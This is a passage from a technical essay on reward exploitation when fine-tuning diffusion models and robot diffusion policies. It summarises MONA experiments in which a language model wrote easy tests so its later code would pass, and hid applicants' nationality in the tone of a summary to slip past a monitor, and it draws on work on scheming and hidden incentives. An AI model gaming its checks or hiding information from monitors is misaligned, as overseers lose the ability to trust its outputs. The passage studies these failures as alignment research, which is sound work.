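Optimising the same scorer by another method can test whether an exploit depends on DDPO's treatment of denoising steps as decisions. If the exploit also appears when training backpropagates through the sampler, or when training uses only finished images, then it did not require that treatment. A one-step generator would be an even clearer test, because it has no intermediate latents.

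Best-of-n selection is even simpler. It generates n images from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. If 1% of the base model's images for "six turtles" contained text that misled LLaVA, a batch of 100 would include at least one such image 63% of the time, and selection would tend to pick it without any training.

The test is more informative when the exploit appears. Best-of-n cannot find images that the base model almost never makes, such as pure noise. When no two images tie, its KL divergence from the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 3.6 for n = 100. A weak method may fail to find an exploit because it did not optimise hard enough, so a fair comparison has to compare the methods at the same reward.

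For several exploits, there is already some evidence from other methods:

| Exploit | Seen when denoising steps are actions | Seen with another method |
|---|---|---|
| Over-saturated colours | DPOK without its penalty | Supervised fine-tuning; Janus-Pro trained on HPS |
| Simplified scenes under object-detection rewards | Liang and colleagues' critic method | Janus-Pro trained on an object detector |
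| Loss of diversity | DDPO; Flow-GRPO without its penalty | ReFL and DRaFT |
| Noise that inflates file size | DDPO | No matched comparison in these studies |
| Written numbers that mislead LLaVA | DDPO | No matched comparison in these studies |

Fan and colleagues did the supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 of the base model's own images, weighted by reward. The fine-tuned model's images were often over-saturated, even with a KL penalty. They think the fixed dataset caused this, so similar colours may have different causes in the two methods. Janus-Pro produces an image as a sequence of discrete tokens rather than through a chain of denoising steps.

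The evidence is strongest for loss of diversity. In Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' comparison, a version of DRaFT that backpropagates through only the last denoising step lost the most diversity. Its gradient gives an early step no credit for what a later step will do, although the steps share weights. Hong and colleagues cite a report by DRaFT's developers that fine-tuned models sometimes lose diversity and develop visual patterns specific to the reward. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) also lists DRaFT among earlier methods that suffer from reward exploitation.

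The comparison is incomplete for DDPO's two best-known exploits. Black and colleagues trained with reward-weighted regression on the file-size reward, but that method never reached as high a reward as DDPO, so even an absence of noise images would not settle whether the exploit depends on several steps. Testing the turtle prompts would require a run with the same base model and LLaVA scorer under a method such as AWM or DiffusionNFT. Any sufficiently strong optimiser would probably find that exploit, since the weakness lies in how LLaVA processes images.

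### The concern in MONA

The strongest case for worrying about optimisation over several steps comes from work on language-model agents. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reward exploitation. In the single-step kind, one undesirable action gets a high reward. In the multi-step kind, an undesirable strategy gets a high return through at least two steps, neither of which is enough alone. An overseer who approves each step separately may miss the strategy.

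In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code would pass. The model earned a high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. Although each test was acceptable on its own, the model was writing easy tests so that it could pass them later.

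In another, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after seeing only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one with the same finances, then used that difference to make its decision. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality but did not catch this.

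MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains each step only on its own reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future. Later rewards do not affect the training of earlier steps, so the model gains nothing from writing easy tests to help itself later. MONA prevented the multi-step exploits in both experiments and in a third, where an agent in a simple grid world could block a camera to collect extra reward. It does not help with single-step exploits, and Farquhar and colleagues say current systems probably don't need it.

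### Does a denoising step count as a step?

In MONA, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could take into account. A denoising chain has no reward before the end, and its environment only returns the latent that the sampler has just drawn. Random sampling alone does not end a step, since MONA counts a language model's whole written answer as one step even though the model chooses its words partly at random. By the same standard, a whole denoising chain is one step, and both of DDPO's exploits are single-step.

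Farquhar and colleagues recommend choosing the largest step that people can still evaluate accurately. People can evaluate a finished picture, but not an early latent that looks like static. If generating the whole picture counts as one step, each episode contains only that step, so MONA's restriction to immediate reward changes nothing.

If we count every denoising step separately anyway, the definition covers far too much, because a good picture of a fox also needs many steps that would each be insufficient alone. The easy tests were a problem because an early action weakened the check on a later one. When a frozen scorer evaluates only the finished image, no early latent can weaken the check.

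The hidden message in the loan experiment arose partly because the second step needed the nationality but did not receive the original application, so the summary was the only way to pass it on. In a denoising chain, every step receives the full prompt. The latent still has to carry forward what earlier steps and the sampler's noise have determined, such as where the fox is, but this information ends up in the picture, and a terminal reward gives no incentive to hide it.

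Methods with step-level rewards come closer to MONA's setting. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO credits each step only with its immediate gain, which resembles MONA's short-sighted training, but it measures that gain by finishing the image and scoring the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan experiment, where they judged each summary by having a frozen model make the loan decision. The hidden message returned because the approval now depended on the outcome. Short-sighted credit alone therefore doesn't provide the protection MONA is meant to give.

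### Letting the base model finish the image

Farquhar and colleagues also separated the two kinds of exploit by having a frozen, untrained model take the second step. If the trained first step still succeeds, the strategy needs little coordination. In the loan experiment, ordinary training first found such a strategy, then moved to a better one that required both steps to learn together.

The same test works for denoising, by starting a chain with the fine-tuned model and letting the base model finish it. As an example of what to look for, the table compares two solutions for the two-step chain. Both have an average reward of −3, compared with −7 for the base model.

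| Solution | First step fine-tuned, second from the base model | First step from the base model, second fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | −4 | −4 |
| a = 5, b = −3 | −12 | −28 |

In the first solution, each fine-tuned step is useful on its own. The second is a multi-step strategy in MONA's sense, because either fine-tuned step without the other makes the result worse than the base model's. But plain gradient ascent from the base model reaches the first solution, and a path penalty disfavors the second.

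Barceló and colleagues ran half of this test on their face model. They used models trained with DDPO on the two file-size rewards and the aesthetic reward to sample 15 chains of 40 steps, switching to the base model at different points. Most of the change in the final image came from the early steps, and switching halfway made little difference. The early latents evidently carried information that the base model could use. If the fine-tuned model's early steps had encoded information that only its own late steps could use, the base model should not have been able to produce a similar image from those latents.

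The result is suggestive, but the test was small and compared the images' similarity rather than their scores. The B2-DiffuRL paper found that changes too small to see can still alter a scorer's output, so late steps might add reward without visibly changing the picture. Barceló and colleagues also stopped training early, whereas coordination in the loan experiment appeared only later. A fuller test would score the images after each switch, repeat the comparison at several points in a long run, and let the base model begin chains that the fine-tuned model finishes.

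Flow-GRPO provides some indirect evidence against multi-step strategies. Liu and colleagues used more denoising steps for test images than for training, but the poor image quality and loss of diversity caused by training without a penalty persisted. A strategy in which particular steps relied on one another would probably be more fragile, though the network could still tie its behaviour to the noise level rather than to a step's position in the chain.

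### Predicting the image and planning for it

Early steps also seem to look ahead because a diffusion model learns in pretraining, before it receives any reward, to predict the finished image from every latent. Farquhar and colleagues similarly point out that a language model trained only to predict the next word can still produce coherent paragraphs.

These predictions are useful even without fine-tuning. Black and colleagues tested universal guidance, which applies a scorer to the clean image predicted at each step and nudges the latent towards a higher score, without changing the network's weights. For the prompt "wolf", this raised the base model's average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14, a smaller gain than DDPO's. The base model's predictions were therefore good enough for the guidance program to steer with, using the scorer, but the network itself only supplied the predictions.

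Finding a prediction of the final image inside a fine-tuned network would therefore be weak evidence of planning. A better test is whether fine-tuning changes how well the prediction matches the average result. To measure this, one can record the predicted image at a given latent, finish the chain from there a hundred times, and average the final images. For a well-trained base model, the prediction and the average should roughly agree, since the prediction is already an average of the possible images. Reward fine-tuning has no term that keeps them in agreement. Wan and colleagues' gap, described earlier, measures the same mismatch in terms of velocity.

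A mismatch could also arise without planning, since a terminal reward doesn't directly constrain the intermediate steps. Stronger evidence would be a fine-tuned model that regularly produces early latents whose predicted images score worse but whose finished images score better, and does so more often than the base model starting from the same latents. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* shows two chains whose predicted scores dip and then recover, but it doesn't show what the base model does from the same latents, so the dips could be noise in the early predictions.

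## When would incentives reach beyond the image?

With a frozen scorer, a finished image has no effect on later rewards, and the next chain starts from fresh noise. But if a denoising chain produces a movement of a robot's arm, that movement changes the world in which the next chain starts. The denoising mathematics can be the same in both cases, which suggests that an incentive to reach beyond the current output comes from that output's effect on later rewards.

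### A denoising chain inside a robot's task

Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned robots of this kind in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*. A diffusion policy first learns from human demonstrations. Given the robot's current situation, it denoises random numbers into a short sequence of movements, usually four or eight. Their method, DPPO, places DDPO's decision process inside the robot's decision process.

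Let s_n be the situation at the robot's nth decision, and a_(n,t) the action at noise level t. Then a_(n,T) is pure noise and a_(n,0) is the finished action. The two layers fit together like this:

| | Earlier denoising steps | Last denoising step |
|---|---|---|
| State | s_n and a_(n,t) | s_n and a_(n,1) |
| Action | a_(n,t−1) | a_(n,0) |
| What happens next | a_(n,t−1) replaces a_(n,t) in the state | the robot moves, the situation becomes s_(n+1), and the sampler draws new noise |
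| Reward | 0 | R(s_n, a_(n,0)), or R_n for short |

The return for a decision includes the rewards of all later decisions, discounted by a factor γ_env:

G_n = R_n + γ_env · R_(n+1) + γ_env² · R_(n+2) + ...

The denoising step that produces a_(n,t) then gets the advantage

A = γ_den^t · ( G_n − V̂(s_n) )

where V̂(s_n) is a learned estimate of the return from that situation. (In practice, Ren and colleagues use a refined version of this estimate with less variance.) The second discount, γ_den, works inside the chain and gives noisier steps less weight. If it is 0.9, the last step gets full weight and the step nine places earlier gets about 39%.

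V̂ depends on the robot's situation and ignores the half-denoised action, so every step in a chain shares the same baseline. Ren and colleagues found this crucial on difficult tasks. Liang and colleagues' critic for images instead evaluates the noisy latents.

DPPO did well on long tasks with sparse rewards. In a simulated task where two robot arms work together, its success rate exceeded 90%. For a furniture-assembly task called One-leg, Ren and colleagues pretrained a policy on 50 simulated demonstrations and fine-tuned it in simulation. Without further training, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on a real robot. A simpler policy, which draws its action from a single Gaussian, succeeded 88% of the time in simulation but never on the real robot. Adding an imitation loss changed the Gaussian policy's success rates to 53% in simulation and 50% on the real robot.

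The advantage did not extend to every task. On a simulated running task, methods that also trained on stored demonstrations needed far fewer samples than DPPO. DPPO can also take up to twice as long to train as simpler policies. Ren and colleagues attribute its success partly to the way the inner denoising chain helps the robot explore. Each denoising step adds noise but also moves the action back towards the demonstrated behaviour, so the robot tries varied but sensible movements.

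### The task supplies the incentive

In this example, the can-collecting robot from earlier has two decisions left. It can drive to the charger now and collect three cans afterwards, or collect one can now and run out of power. If the policy currently chooses each option half the time and γ_env is 0.9, the average return is 1.85.

| Command | Cans now | Cans later | Credit from the full return | Credit from the immediate reward |
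|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the charger | 0 | 3 | +0.85 | −0.5 |
| Collect the nearest can | 1 | 0 | −0.85 | +0.5 |

Training on the full return strengthens every denoising step that led to the charging command, while training on only the immediate reward weakens those steps. The denoising discount changes the size of these updates but not their direction.

A network that produced the command in a single step would get the same credit. The incentive to charge the battery therefore comes from the robot's task, and the denoising chain passes it on to the individual steps. If the task ended after one decision, G_n would be just the immediate reward, and DPPO would reduce to DDPO with the robot's situation in place of the prompt.

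In a real example from the furniture experiments, the pretrained policy failed when it pushed down a peg that was out of line with its hole, then let go, and the peg toppled over. The fine-tuned policy kept correcting the peg's position until the peg was in the hole. The robot received a reward only when it completed a stage of the task, so an aligned peg had instrumental value. The Gaussian policy had the same task and reward, so its training also favoured aligned pegs.

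A later method drops the inner decision process altogether. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Score-Based Diffusion Policy Compatible with Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Transport*, train a network Q(s, a) to estimate the return from taking action a in situation s. They then train the diffusion policy with the ordinary denoising loss, weighting each pair of situation and action by

H(s, a) = max( 0, u(s) + v(a) + Q(s, a) ) / (2λ)

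Here u and v are learned functions that help match actions to situations, and λ controls how selective the matching is. Other things being equal, an action with a higher estimated return gets more weight. A command that charges the battery can therefore gain weight because of its later benefits, even though no denoising step counts as a decision.

Sun and colleagues report that their method matched or beat existing ones on three simulated tasks. They criticise DPPO for depending on a particular architecture and for lacking closed-loop control, in which a robot adjusts its movements as it observes their effects. The second criticism is only partly fair, because DPPO's policy receives a new observation before each run of movements, though not during one. Both studies are more than a year old and rely mainly on simulation, so they are weak evidence of how well such policies perform in 2026.

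### Where an episode ends

Ren and colleagues suggest applying the two-layer process to image generation over several turns with human feedback. Whether this would create incentives that carry across turns depends on where the episode ends, regardless of which unit the designers call an episode.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit with a reward at its end, such as a game of chess. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly pressures a model to take account of the consequences of its actions. Identifying it requires checking which consequences can change the update to the model's weights. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode lasts at most six months, and possibly much less, because no update can depend on anything that happens after training ends.

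This limits the direct pressure from training, but the network may still learn a longer-term goal. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could learn to aim for as many coins as possible over all time. *Scheming AIs* treats that possibility separately from what training rewards.

In DDPO, the incentivized episode is the generation of one image. It spans all the denoising steps, because the terminal reward affects the update to every step.

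A batch is usually a collection of separate episodes. Flow-GRPO compares each image's score with those of the others in its group, but an image can't affect the other scores if the scorer evaluates each image separately. If the scorer evaluated them together, an image might be able to lower the others' scores, and training would reward that. For a group of two with rewards r_1 and r_2, the first image's advantage before dividing by the standard deviation is r_1 − (r_1 + r_2)/2 = (r_1 − r_2)/2, which rises as r_2 falls. A reward for the diversity of a whole batch would also extend the incentivized episode to the batch.

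### Editing sessions

In an editing session, a user asks for a series of changes, and each edit starts from the result of the last. Suppose the instructions are to add a fox, then a bicycle beside it, then a tree behind them. A fox that fills the picture may look best after the first edit but leave no space for the rest. These scores, out of 5, are invented:

| First edit | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Average |
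|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large fox that fills the picture | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A smaller fox with space around it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Empty space in the picture can now be worth preserving, like charge in the robot's battery. But whether training encourages the smaller fox depends on which scores affect the update to the first edit.

*MT-EditFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains on three-turn sessions and uses the scores from the whole session. A vision-language model rates from 1 to 5 how well each edit follows its instruction, and a consistency measure checks whether the parts of the final image that should have stayed the same still match the original. The algorithm turns the average rating and the consistency measure into separate advantages, adds them, and applies the sum to every denoising step of every turn. The incentivized episode is therefore the full session of three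 edits, and training would favour the smaller fox.

Training on several turns raised the editing model FLUX.1-Kontext-dev's overall third-turn score from 38.7 to 45.6 on EdiVal-Bench, a benchmark for multi-turn editing. Some of this gain doesn't depend on rewards from later turns, because training on single edits also raised the third-turn score significantly, though by less. A model that makes fewer mistakes in each edit also leaves a better image for the next one.

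Huang and colleagues tried their session reward with both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT. DiffusionNFT, which does not treat denoising steps as actions, did slightly better, with a third-turn score of 45.6 against 44.0. As with the robot, the incentive to prepare for later turns comes from the outer task and doesn't require the denoising steps to be actions.

A shared session reward also allows the kind of multi-step exploit that MONA aims to prevent. The vision-language model judges each edit by comparing the new image with the previous one, so an early edit partly determines how the next is judged. For example, if the second instruction is to darken the sky, making the sky unusually bright in the first edit could make the darkening easier to see. The consistency measure discourages some of these tricks, and the instructions are fixed in advance, so an edit cannot influence what the user asks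 for next. A higher session score would not show whether a model had learned such a trick.

In *Edit-R2*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) also describe editing as a decision process over three turns, where the goal is to maximise the sum of the turns' rewards. They point out that an edit's value depends partly on whether it preserves what later turns depend on. At each turn, their model first rewrites the user's instruction to include earlier requirements, such as making every new object purple, and then edits the image. The reward depends on how well the edit follows the instruction, how consistent the image is with the original, and whether the edit respects the requirements of the whole session.

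However, the published update formula credits each turn only with its own reward:

A_k = ( r_k − mean reward at turn k ) / ( standard deviation at turn k )

The mean and standard deviation are calculated across the parallel sessions still running at turn k. A session stops if an edit's reward falls below 0.5, but this doesn't reduce the credit given to earlier edits. If the code follows the formula, the first edit in the example is judged only on its own turn's reward, 5 against 4, so training favours the large fox. The incentivized episode is then one turn, made up of the rewritten instruction and the image made from it. An early edit can still affect later rewards, but the update gives it no credit or blame for them.

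Edit-R2 nevertheless improved results in later turns. On Ye and colleagues' own benchmark, the base model's average score at the third turn rose from 57.9 to 65.4. On EdiVal-Bench, the same score rose only from 44.7 to 45.3. The training data came from the same pipeline as the first benchmark, which may partly explain the larger gain there. These gains show that a model can get better at long sessions without being rewarded for planning ahead.

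A tool-using system can leave the denoising network out of training. *GMO-E²DIT* (2026), a paper on images for online shops, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that plans edits and judges the results, while the image editor stays frozen. The agent earns one reward for its initial plan and others for its later judgements, such as correctly recognising that a session should continue. Each round's reward reinforces only what the agent wrote in that round, so that poor later judgements do not discourage good planning. The denoising chain is part of the environment, and training does not optimise its steps.

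### Effects that cross episodes

An image can influence later training even if the episode being optimized ends with that image's score. In DDPO, for instance, a high-scoring fox image raises the running average for its prompt, so later images for that prompt get less credit for the same score. This influence would create direct training pressure only if the later result fed back into the update to the earlier action, which does not happen here.

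The same distinction applies when developers use generated images as training data. Each image affects the next model and, through it, later images. If developers select images by their current scores, they don't reward an image's effect on the next model. Some kinds of image could still become more common over several rounds, perhaps because a network learns them easily, but the model would not have been rewarded for causing that change.

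If the scorer learns from the model's images, those images have another way to affect later scores. They might make the scorer more lenient, for example by filling its training data with a style that it then learns to accept. A standard policy gradient would reinforce this effect only if developers waited for the scorer to be retrained and credited the earlier images with the scores of later ones.

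Rewards based on later user behaviour extend incentives beyond the image more directly. Suppose a company scores an image by how many more images the user requests over the following week. The incentivized episode then lasts a week, and training favours any effect on the user that leads to more requests. An image that left the user dissatisfied enough to keep trying could score as well as one they liked enough to come back for more. This incentive would exist even if the generator made the whole image in a single step.

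The company could instead get a score immediately by using a model that predicts the user's behaviour. *Scheming AIs* doesn't count predicted consequences as part of the incentivized episode, because the update depends on the prediction and not on what the user actually does. But it notes that a perfect predictor could produce the same updates as waiting a week. An immediate reward therefore doesn't guarantee that training ignores long-term effects.

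### When selection reveals a hidden incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning algorithms exploit their influence on their own future inputs. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance. It is "revealed" if the algorithm would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" otherwise. A learner that lacks the capacity or data may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive.

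Their reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the algorithm is supposed to maximize only the current reward. An algorithm therefore passes the test if its agent learns to defect.

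A simple policy gradient almost always passed. Adding population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth, often made it fail. Cooperative agents benefit from their own earlier cooperation, so they tend to be among those copied. Failure was more common with larger populations and more frequent copying. Selection between agents revealed an incentive that had been hidden under the policy gradient alone, even though the rewards had not changed.

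Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes failed even without selection between agents. In three of five runs, the agent continued to cooperate about 80% to 90% of the time. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn an average of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly receives −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so its estimated value for cooperation can match or exceed its estimate for defection. Leaving future rewards out of the formula therefore did not always prevent the agent from learning to choose actions that increase them.

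A supervised-learning test gave similar results. The learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best immediate prediction was zero for each. Predicting more than 0.5 for one increased the current error but made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent predicted values near zero, while those trained with population-based training often predicted more than 0.5.

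Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose articles changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, and it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below that level. The simulation made some change inevitable, so only the additional change is evidence of a revealed incentive. The experiment used a very small network and invented users.

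The proposed remedy, context swapping, regularly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner benefits from its earlier actions. It restored nearly normal behaviour in both simple tests, except that agents in some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

DDPO and Flow-GRPO use policy gradients, the kind of method that passed the prisoner's dilemma test. With a frozen scorer and separate prompts, the images have no effect on later rewards, so selecting the best of several training runs would not reveal an incentive to influence those rewards. The risk is greater if each run retrains its own scorer and developers repeatedly copy the run with the highest recent score. A run might then be selected because its earlier images had caused its scorer to give inflated scores. *Scheming AIs* notes that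 this sort of outer selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradient descent. It would probably be especially weak with only a few runs to choose from.

Using one scorer for all the runs would remove much of this advantage, since every run would benefit from its leniency. But sharing a scorer resembles context swapping, and the news simulation is a reason to test it before relying on it. To test it directly, one could train two groups of image generators with the same selection procedure, one group with a shared scorer and the other with separate scorers, then use an independent frozen scorer to check whether higher scores reflected better images.
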